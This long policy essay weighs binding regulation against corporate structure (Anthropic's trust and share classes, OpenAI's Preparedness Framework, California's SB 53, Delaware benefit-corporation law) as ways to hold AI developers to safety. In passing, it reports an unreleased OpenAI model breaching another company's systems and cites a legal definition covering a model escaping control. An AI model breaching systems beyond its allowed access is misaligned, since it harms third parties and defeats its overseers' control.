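# Binding regulation or corporate structure: how AI developers should be held to safety

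## The question and the means of constraining an AI developer

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. It can bind itself to safety through its legal form, board and policies, or lawmakers can bind it through statutes and mandatory standards. The choice matters most when a developer's tests suggest that a finished model is dangerous and a rival is about to release its own model. Someone must then be able to stop the release, and someone else must be able to force that person to stop it if they would rather go ahead.

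OpenAI came close to this situation in 2026. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, the company announced that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI made this classification itself, under a policy it wrote, the *Preparedness Framework*. Under this policy, the company does not deploy a model at the lower "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards are enough. Management makes the final decision, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and a board committee oversees major releases, according to OpenAI's 2025 update on its voluntary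 commitments. The company later released Astra with stronger safeguards but held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Everyone in that chain works for OpenAI or sits on a board within its structure. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that at most laboratories outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Three of its authors work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends, an interest the paper declares. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and satisfy itself that the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully. Even with these conditions, the policy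 lets OpenAI change its requirements in response to the event that puts most pressure on them.

### Means of constraint, from the inside outwards

Under an internal policy, the company writes the rules, its own staff check compliance, and management decides what follows a breach. For AI developers, the policy is usually a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when a model shows them. The company can also rewrite the policy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported such a revision in August, after an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI can tighten or loosen its rules without any outsider's consent.

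Corporate structure is harder to change because the charter and other legal documents set the share classes and the rules for electing the board. Founders and investors write these documents, and directors oversee the managers. If the directors fail, whoever has the votes can replace them, and shareholders can sometimes sue. Anthropic has gone further than most by letting the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake, elect a majority of its board. A board's formal power may not be enough to make its decisions last. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, but he was back within days.

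A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company writes or whose wording it accepts. Journalists and researchers check compliance as far as their access allows, and a company that breaks the promise loses some reputation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one example; Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, counts it among the voluntary, industry-led safeguards that the federal government has favored. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI and described voluntary commitments as the weakest design, though the ratings are one person's judgment. Rost included them because they are the mechanism actually in operation for the most capable systems.

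A standards body, a trade association or several developers together write an industry standard, so no single company controls the drafting. Assessors or the firms themselves check compliance, and a firm that falls short may lose a certificate or a customer. Around the end of November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed shared safety standards so that firms taking more precautions would not fall behind. Their proposal does not settle how the standards would be enforced, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

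Courts impose liability only after somebody has suffered harm, although the prospect of paying damages may change a company's conduct beforehand. Judges and legislatures set the rule, which in negligence is that a company must take reasonable care. The injured party has to find and prove the breach, and a company that loses pays damages.

A disclosure duty is a law that requires developers to file information with a public agency, with fines for missing or false filings. It does not require them to withhold a model they have disclosed to be dangerous. The main American example is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, and large developers to publish a safety framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation, according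 to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the statute.

An independent audit lets an outsider check the information behind a developer's filings. A law or contract sets what the auditor examines and what follows a bad report, which may be publication, a fine, or perhaps nothing. Tam notes that Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have nearly the same access as an employee. Rosenbacke and colleagues doubt that access is enough, and compare the evaluator with a bank supervisor. The bank does not control the supervisor's pay, and the supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders, and eventually freeze a product. An evaluator who works in the building and has a right to publish still lacks this independence and these powers.

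A licence, or a power to block, is the constraint furthest from the company's control. A legislature sets the test, a public authority applies it, and a company that fails may not sell its product or must withdraw it. The US Food and Drug Administration has this power over medical devices, including more than 1,250 that use AI. The measures Rost lists are recalls, compulsory label changes and withdrawal of marketing authorization. Bills in Congress would create ways to suspend or shut down dangerous AI systems, but none had become law by late November 2026.

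### How a standard becomes binding

A standard is only a recommendation until something makes it binding, and the simplest way to do that is through a contract. A cloud provider, an insurer or a large customer can write the standard into an agreement, and a developer that departs from it may then lose the service, the cover or the sale. Developers can also impose obligations on their customers. The law firm Thompson Coburn expects developers covered by the Illinois law to require business users to report misuse or safety incidents. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and a laboratory facing a halt to years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work elsewhere. Rosenbacke and colleagues raise this problem but still consider contracts a sensible start. In the years before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks policed one another by agreement. Their clearing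 house inspected members and suspended or expelled any that fell short, a role later taken over by statute.

A law can also refer to a standard, as California's SB 53 does in a small way. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting if its standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer may then declare that it will comply by following that document. From that point, meeting the document's standards counts as compliance with the state's reporting rule, and failing to meet them violates state law and can carry a fine, even if the document is only advisory at the federal level.

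Courts are the remaining means of constraining a developer. They judge negligence by what a reasonably careful company would have done, and may treat an industry standard as evidence of that. Ignoring the standard can therefore count against a developer, while following it is a good but not complete defence. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, even though carrying them was not yet general practice. The court reasoned that a whole industry may lag behind ordinary prudence.

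### Directors' duties and the public benefit corporation

How far a company will go without such pressure depends partly on what duties its directors owe and to whom. In an ordinary corporation in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors must seek to maximize the company's long-term value for its stockholders. They may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end, as Vice Chancellor Cook restated in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (July 2026). Much safety work meets this standard because accidents bring lawsuits and drive customers away.

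The harder case is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who decide on an activity and profit from it. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI ran the evaluation, but another company's systems were broken into. Directors whose only goal is stockholder value have little reason to consider such a cost unless it comes back to the developer through liability, a fine or lost business.

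The public benefit corporation loosens this constraint. Delaware has offered the form since 2013, and Anthropic uses it. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, however, directors satisfy this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no duty to members of the public on account of the benefit. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. Someone injured by a model may still sue the company for the injury, but cannot sue the directors for balancing the interests badly.

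Cook's ruling was the first on these duties, according to Greecher, Griffin-Stanco and colleagues (2026) in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. The company, MPower, finances international students. A special committee of its board had approved emergency funding that would raise two lenders' combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85% and dilute everyone else. According to the complaint, holders of more than half the stock had objected and never got a vote. Cook dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs had not pleaded facts that could overcome the statutory protection. The case did not concern AI safety, but the same protection would probably cover a board that delays a profitable model out of caution. It would also cover a disinterested board that releases such a model, if the directors had informed themselves and the choice was not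 beyond all reason.

### Which companies and which harms

A company needs to know before it starts training whether a rule covers it, so a statute cannot simply apply to "the most capable models". Lawmakers have therefore used a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a rule applies. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly usable model with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million including affiliates, have heavier duties.

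Computation is only a proxy for capability, and the relation between the two can change as training methods improve, so SB 53 requires a yearly review of the definitions. More direct measures also have problems. OpenAI wants to base its proposed limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts how a text continues. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published.

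Catastrophic risk also has a legal definition, though the thresholds for harm vary from law to law. AGORA's text of SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

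### The positions

One position holds that corporate structure can be enough to hold AI developers to safety. People inside the company see the test results first, and if its directors are free to put safety ahead of profit, they can stop a release without waiting for an agency to understand the problem. Whether humans lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back", as Amodei (2026) puts it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. This position depends largely on the character of those in charge, who must be willing to hold a model back without being required to.

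Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants binding rules for AI developers because, he argues, a single company could endanger the public by breaking its voluntary promises. He warned in an essay that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. He proposes mandatory testing and a government power to block unsafe models. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026).

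Opponents hold that binding rules would do more harm than good. President Trump has argued that strict regulation could slow American progress and that China might close the gap. Rosenbacke and colleagues favor oversight but concede the objection that it can disadvantage smaller competitors, since its costs are largely fixed and the biggest laboratories bear them most easily. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

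A position between these camps is that the law should enforce the rules companies write for themselves. The developer, which knows its models best, drafts the safety framework, and the state penalizes it for departing from the text. SB 53 works this way. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice. The worry is that companies will write themselves easy terms. Safety advocates were similarly suspicious of a leaked draft bill from Anthropic in October. They complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised changes, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

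Most people in the dispute combine these means but disagree over which one must hold developers to safety when it conflicts with profit. Amodei runs a public benefit corporation, publicizes its voluntary steps, asks Congress for binding rules and would leave companies liable for harm even when they comply with those rules. The choice between voluntary steps and law can affect how strict a safeguard is. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days after training a new model before using it in research on later ones, whereas the law Amodei proposes would require 60 to 90 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A trial naturally starts small, but Anthropic would also be observing the 14-day wait while its rivals carried on.

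## The case for relying on corporate structure

The people who train a model are the first to learn what it can do. They run the early tests, read the logs and see failures that never reach a published report. A regulator learns of these failures later, usually from the company itself. Supporters of relying on corporate structure conclude that insiders should have the power to stop a release. In their view, company law should put suitable people in charge and protect them when they use that power.

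Directors can also act fast. A board can meet by phone on the day a bad test result arrives and stop a release that evening. SB 53, by comparison, allows 15 days just for reporting a critical incident.

A duty in a company's governing documents can also be broader than one in a statute. A model that put much of a country's office staff out of work within a year would fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only deaths, serious injuries and property damage. Anthropic's charter commits the company to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A director worried about mass unemployment could cite that purpose without waiting for a legislature to act, though it is so general that it rules out very little.

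When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it argued that ordinary corporate governance serves the public less well as a company's externalities, the harms it imposes on the public, grow. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how it affects them, but the general public has no contract to negotiate. Anthropic expected AI's externalities to be larger than any before. Laws and social norms restrain other industries that impose such harms, but AI had moved too fast for them, so the company tried to build some of the missing restraint into its own structure. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers for the company who helped design the trust, give the same account of the founders' motives in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

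This argument supports relying on corporate structure while the law lags behind. It gives no reason to oppose outside rules once lawmakers catch up, and Amodei himself is asking for such rules.

### The race to the top

A careful company's structure restrains only that company. Amodei's answer is a "race to the top". If a developer adopts a safety practice and still sells good models, engineers who care about safety will prefer to work there, and businesses that fear an embarrassing failure will prefer to buy from it. Rivals will lose staff and customers until they copy the practice. The first company will then have lost its advantage and have a reason to go further.

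The careful company has to stay near the front for this to work. Anthropic made the same point in 2023, and according to Morley and colleagues, its founders believed that the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, Amodei described the goal as making the industry better "regardless of whether Anthropic is winning or losing at any given time". That is slightly at odds with the theory, since a company that is losing badly has few engineers or customers that its rivals would want.

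Safety frameworks are probably the best evidence that AI developers compete on safety. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Governments were pressing for such policies in the same months, around the AI summits in Britain and South Korea, so competition does not fully explain them.

Competitors can also copy a framework more easily than a delay, which loses sales immediately and helps whoever does not delay. Anthropic appears to accept this limit. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus filed on 26 October that the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow the pace of development only if the whole industry did. Amodei sounded firmer on the day of the listing. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record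 IPO*, he promised that Anthropic would pace training and deployment for as long as it took to be confident that its systems were safe. He also promised that it would not bend to business or political pressure. But a chief executive's message of this kind commits a company to much less than a prospectus, which companies draft with care because investors can sue if it is misleading.

### What Delaware law asks of the directors

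If Anthropic's board held back a model at a loss, it would first defend the decision by pointing to the company's status as a public benefit corporation. Directors must balance profit, the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, but Delaware's statute does not rank or weight the three. The board could therefore be within the law whether it gave up $10 billion by holding back a model or released the model to earn that money.

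Courts defer to an informed and disinterested choice, as the plaintiffs in the MPower case found, and two further provisions widen this protection. Under one, owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when striking the balance. Anthropic's board includes Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each held more than 240 million shares, including some stock options, at the end of September. Each holding was worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83. Under this provision, the two can still count as disinterested when they weigh safety against the share price.

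Under the other provision, a director with no conflict of interest who gets the balance wrong is not treated as acting in bad faith or disloyally unless the charter provides otherwise. Most Delaware companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but the law does not let them excuse bad faith or disloyalty. Such a director would therefore be unlikely to pay damages for neglecting the public benefit.

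Listing made it far easier for Anthropic's stockholders to sue over the balance, though no easier for them to win. While the company was private, the plaintiffs needed 2% of the shares between them. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the value of the outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion at the offering price, which would make a 2% stake worth some $22 billion. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough, or roughly 24,100 shares at the offering price. A university endowment or a mid-sized charity could buy that many to argue that the board was neglecting safety, and a hedge fund could do the same to argue that it was neglecting profit.

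Members of the public cannot sue to hold a public benefit corporation's directors to its promised public benefit. Anthropic's purpose is so broad that if anyone with an interest in the long-term benefit of humanity could sue, everyone could, including competitors, and the board might spend more time in court than supervising the company. But the exclusion leaves the intended beneficiaries without any means of holding directors to the promise. They may not even receive an account of how the company has kept it, because a public benefit corporation has to report on its public benefit only to its stockholders, at least every two years. No outsider has to check the report unless the charter or bylaws require it.

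Anthropic conceded most of this in 2023, when it explained that the legal form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them answer to it or give them an incentive to put it first. Directors' usual incentives all favor stockholders, because stockholders elect them, can remove them and often pay them in shares.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's solution was to create a stockholder that does not profit from the stock. In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for particular people, who can sue them if they do it badly. Delaware also allows purpose trusts, which have an aim instead of beneficiaries. Anthropic's trust has the same aim as the company, and its trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic responsibly balances profit against its public benefit and the interests of those it affects.

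A trust without beneficiaries needs someone else to enforce it. According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement gives that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, but again not to the public.

The trust is meant to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Anthropic's board chose the original five after a year-long search. They included the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with a long history in national security, and the founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended. The other three ran charitable organizations. The trustees may request any information reasonably suited to their purpose, but the company can withhold some of it, for instance to protect customer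 confidentiality or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

Their main power is to elect and remove directors, which they do through a special class of shares called Class T. In 2023 they elected one of the five directors, and that number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic said it started slowly partly so that it could correct mistakes in an untried design, and partly because a young company runs better with few people to consult and does less damage if it errs. The trust now elects four of the board's seven directors.

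A director in one of those four seats can vote to delay a profitable model without fearing that investors will vote them out. Class T also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain major corporate actions, but not to block them, so a trustee who objects has to work through the directors.

### The share classes in the 2026 prospectus

The October prospectus set up five classes of stock, only one of which is for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The rights in the table come from NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express.

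| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and existing holders, including the founders | One per share; 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders | One share with 50.1% of general votes | None |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Generally converts to Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
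| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | One share that elects and removes four of seven directors; generally no vote on other matters | None |

"General votes" here covers the election of the three directors the trust does not choose and the other matters that go to stockholders. Each founder who remains a member of Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Any four of the seven can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The prospectus contains a warning that buyers of Class A stock cannot change the result "regardless of how they vote".

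Founders of technology companies often keep control through shares with extra votes. The trust's share is less usual, though Lichtenberg's title names the New York Times as a model. A family trust there holds most of the shares that elect a majority of the board. The family owns part of the newspaper and profits from it, whereas Anthropic's trustees do not profit from the trust's share. Anthropic told investors in a filing that its combination of the two had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. It also cautioned that the structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover harder.

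The case for corporate structure depends partly on preventing takeovers, because a cautious board is of little use if a less cautious buyer can replace it. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board will split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and the Class F share has lapsed. A hostile buyer will then be unable to replace all the directors at a single annual meeting.

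### Who can remove the chief executive

The board can dismiss Amodei, the chief executive, but the trustees cannot. Under Delaware's ordinary rule, dismissal takes a majority of the directors present, or four votes if all seven attend. The trust's four directors can therefore dismiss him if they agree. If one of them sides with him, the vote fails three to four, and the trustees would have to replace that director and try again. The founders cannot prevent this with their general votes, which fill only the other three seats.

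In early October, before the listing, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other stockholders, so the trust lacked the majority it had the right to elect. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Amodei, broke ties. On its face, this rule would have let him settle a tied vote about his own job, although a court would probably have examined such a vote closely.

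### Who can block a model

Management can hold back a model at any time. If management wants to release it, the board can overrule that decision by a majority vote, which takes four of seven votes at a full meeting. The Standard reports that in October the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both, so it chose every member of the committee most closely concerned with whether a model is safe to release.

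Stockholders have no direct say over a release. An investor could propose a resolution asking the company to wait or to hurry, but it would fail without the support of four founders. Even if it passed, it would normally be only advisory, because Delaware law puts the board in charge of running a company.

Whether directors would use their power to delay new models depends partly on whether the company could afford a delay. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The share offering and a private sale of stock to six technology companies then brought in more than $100 billion. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, mostly of computing capacity, and about $70 billion of that falls due within twelve months. It could therefore meet the next year's commitments about three times over, before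 salaries and other running costs. That supports Amodei's claim that the listing strengthened the company's resolve. But over $800 billion falls due later, and Anthropic will presumably need revenue from new models to pay it. Anthropic seems able to afford a delay of a few months, but an open-ended one could put the company at risk.

Anthropic warned investors in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions against their short-, medium- or long-term financial interests, according to a draft described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Anyone who buys the stock after that warning will find it harder to complain if the company puts caution ahead of their returns.

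### Who can change or abolish the trust

The trust's powers rest partly on the company's charter and partly on a separate trust agreement. The charter is hard to change against the trustees' will, because Delaware requires the board to approve an amendment before stockholders vote on it, and the trust elects most of the board. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing also required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes before stockholders could turn the Class T share into ordinary stock.

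The same goes for giving up the status of a public benefit corporation. Since 2020, Delaware has required only board approval and a majority of the outstanding votes for that step, unless a company's charter requires more. Four founders could supply the votes through Class F, but they would still need at least one of the trust's directors to get the proposal through a full board.

The trust agreement is the weak point. Morley and colleagues described three ways to make major changes to the arrangement as it stood in 2023:

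- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders could impose one without the trustees' consent.

The required supermajority was to grow as the trust gained power. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave a figure for it in 2023, and loops notes that the trust agreement is not public. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Outside investors therefore cannot abolish the trust on their own, but the trustees might not survive a dispute with both the founders and the employees.

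### Whether founders and shareholders can undo it

In June, before the founders' special share was public, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported an objection from Harvard Law that the market would have the final say on safety. The October filing addresses much of that worry by giving the founders a majority of the general vote for as long as Class F lasts. However, this shifts power to people who also have a great deal of money at stake.

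The trust's designers called it an experiment and never claimed that stockholders couldn't change it. They reasoned that a new institution rarely works well at first, so the company needed a way to repair it. They were also right that five trustees who choose their own successors could become negligent or eccentric, and that without an override nobody could replace them. Raising the required stockholder majority over time was a sensible compromise, because it kept the trust easy to repair while mistakes would do little harm and made it harder to change as the stakes rose.

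Anthropic says it gives the founders so much power because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Straits Times contrasts this with SpaceX, which Elon Musk alone controls, and adds that Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. Seven people who must reach a majority are a better safeguard than one. The pledge weakens the founders' financial motive but still leaves a large one, since a fifth of a $20 billion holding is $4 billion.

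These replies work well when the trustees fail, but less well when the trustees are right and the founders are wrong, which is the case an independent trust exists for. The founders would then need the support of employees, whose own wealth often depends on the share price. Legal scholars call the pull of such interests back towards profit "amoral drift". The best remaining protection is publicity, because a listed company would almost certainly have to disclose that its stockholders had stripped the trust of its powers. The founders would have to explain this to customers, recruits and lawmakers who had heard them praise the trust.

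### Whether the trustees oversee safety

The trustees choose directors, and the directors supervise managers who decide how to test a model. By the time a warning reaches the trustees, several people have had a chance to soften it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The directors it had chosen by October, who included Narasimhan, Liddell and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, fit his description. All three have run or overseen large organizations, and Narasimhan comes from an industry that needs a regulator's approval to sell its products, but none made his career in AI safety research.

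Anthropic expected the trustees to focus on extreme events and long-range questions, such as whether the company rewards its leaders for checking new models for catastrophic risks or for being first to market. They were not meant to run safety work or make daily decisions. On this account, the trust acts like a good owner, who picks sound directors and replaces bad ones. This division of labour is reasonable if the directors and trustees learn of problems in time, but their right to request information helps only if they know what to request.

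One proposal for closing this gap is an internal audit function, which banks and many large companies already have. Internal auditors are employees who check whether the company's controls work and report to the board instead of to the managers they check. At an AI developer, the safety teams would still test the models. The auditors would check whether those teams ran the tests that the safety framework requires, whether the summary that reached the board matches the raw results, and whether anyone fixed the faults found last time. At Anthropic, they could send their reports to the safety and risk committee, with copies to the trustees.

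Internal auditors would have permanent access and would already know the systems, while an outside auditor would have to learn them. But the company would also pay them. The usual remedy is to have a board committee, rather than the chief executive, appoint the head of audit and set the team's budget. Internal audit would still give the board only better information, and a board determined to release a model could do so despite a damning report.

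Another proposal would give safety officers some protection from dismissal, as some independent government agencies do for their commissioners. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, a president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". This was meant to let commissioners make unwelcome decisions without losing their jobs. A developer could appoint a chief safety officer for a fixed term, allow early dismissal only on similar grounds and with the trustees' consent, and let the officer suspend a release until the board had met. At OpenAI, where the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management decides, such an officer could act on a recommendation by temporarily stopping a release.

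The protection depends heavily on where the company writes it down. If it is only in an employment contract, the company can dismiss the officer anyway and pay damages, since courts rarely order a business to take back an executive. A clause in the charter would be stronger, because managers could not change it on their own. Even then, they could cut the officer's staff or leave the officer out of meetings, as governments sometimes do with agencies whose heads they cannot remove. The company would also struggle to remove an officer who was merely bad at the job, which is a real drawback when good judgment about these models is scarce. A short suspension that the board can lift limits the harm a poor officer can do, but it leaves the final decision with the directors.

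## The case for binding rules

Every safeguard in Anthropic's structure leaves the final decision with people inside the company. Supporters of binding rules think this is a mistake even when those people are honest and capable. They argue that most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on outsiders, that competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage, that the pursuit of profit weakens structures built for safety, and that decisions affecting everyone need the public's consent.

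### Harm to outsiders

A company that cares only about profit spends money on safety until another dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected losses. This serves society well if the company bears all the losses. But if a model helped someone start an epidemic, hospitals, employers and the families of the dead would bear most of the losses, even if the developer went bankrupt. Such a developer would therefore spend too little on safety, even if no one there was reckless.

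The law allows directors of a public benefit corporation to spend more on safety than profit alone would justify, but no outsider can make them do so. A binding rule can make them, either by requiring a precaution or by making the company pay if it leaves one out.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales see externalities as a reason to change companies as well. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes their argument that regulation can never make companies bear all the harm they cause. Avoiding harm can also cost less than repairing it, as when a company burns less coal instead of cleaning the air afterwards. They conclude that companies should follow their shareholders' moral preferences as well as their financial ones. The same reasoning probably applies to AI, since leaving a dangerous capability out of a model may cost a developer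 less than it would cost the rest of the world to prepare for its misuse. On this view, the externality argument supports binding rules, but good corporate structure is still necessary.

### Why competition punishes the careful developer

Even a developer that cares about outsiders has rivals, and an example with invented numbers shows the difficulty this creates. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to test a new model carefully or release it fast. The table gives their profits and the losses to outsiders, all in the same unit.

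| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A earns 50, B earns 50, outsiders lose nothing | A earns 25, B earns 65, outsiders lose 30 |
| A is fast | A earns 65, B earns 25, outsiders lose 30 | A earns 40, B earns 40, outsiders lose 60 |

If B is careful, A earns 50 by being careful and 65 by going fast. If B goes fast, A earns 25 by being careful and 40 by going fast. Going fast earns A an extra 15 whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore go fast and earn 40 each, although they would have earned 50 each if both had been careful. When outsiders' losses are included, the total falls from 100 to 20.

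Now suppose that A's charter and trustees make it careful. B still earns more by going fast (65) than by being careful (50), so its choice does not change. A's structure cuts outsiders' losses from 60 to 30, but A's profit falls from 40 to 25, which leaves it less money to train its next model. If A falls far enough behind, fewer people will use its carefully built models and more will use B's.

Amodei's idea of a race to the top implies that these numbers are incomplete, because a fast developer may also lose staff and customers. If those losses exceed 15, being careful is the better choice. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This probably works better for practices that recruits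 can see from outside than for a test that a rival quietly skips. Amodei also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

A large enough penalty for going fast makes being careful the better choice for each developer, whatever the other does. If a fine of 20 is certain, a developer facing a careful rival earns 45 by going fast and 50 by being careful. Facing a fast rival, it earns 20 by going fast and 25 by being careful. Any expected penalty above 15 has the same effect. Both developers then choose to be careful, neither pays the fine, and each earns 10 more than it would have without the rule. A company can therefore sincerely want a law that restricts it, provided the law restricts its rivals too.

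OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a similar problem. Altman and Brockman wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and that it increasingly had to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. The pause shows that a developer will sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage without a law requiring it to, though OpenAI's leaders clearly do not want to keep doing so alone.

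Two companies that expect to compete for years can sometimes do without a law. Each can promise to be careful for as long as the other is. A company that breaks this arrangement gains 15 once and then loses 10 in every later round, because its rival goes fast too. This works only if each company can see what the other is doing and both believe that later rounds will matter. A developer that expects one breakthrough to put it permanently ahead has little reason to worry about later losses.

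A regulator also needs to see what developers are doing. If it catches one fast developer in ten, the fine has to exceed 150 for the expected penalty to exceed 15. That is more than twice the 65 a fast developer earns at best, so the company might be unable to pay, and a court might refuse to impose so much. If audits raise the chance of detection to one in two, a fine above 30 is enough. This is a good reason to combine fines with independent audits, embedded evaluators and incident reports. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would do little even if detection were certain, since a major developer could presumably earn far more by releasing a model a few weeks early. A power to block the release avoids this problem, because a company gains much less from rushing a model it cannot sell.

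The rule also has to apply to both developers. If B is in China, an American fine changes only A's choice. According to InfoCom, Amodei wants to slow Chinese developers by stopping shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off remote access from China to data centers, and acting against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If these measures keep China's developers far enough behind, American companies can take more time without losing the lead. The argument for a domestic rule therefore depends partly on how well these measures work.

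### Why liability may not be enough

Making developers pay for the harm they cause seems like a simpler solution. If a developer in the example had to compensate outsiders for their loss of 30, it would earn more by being careful than by going fast, whatever its rival did: 50 rather than 35 against a careful rival, and 25 rather than 10 against a fast one. Courts could then keep both developers careful without any agency having to decide how to test a model.

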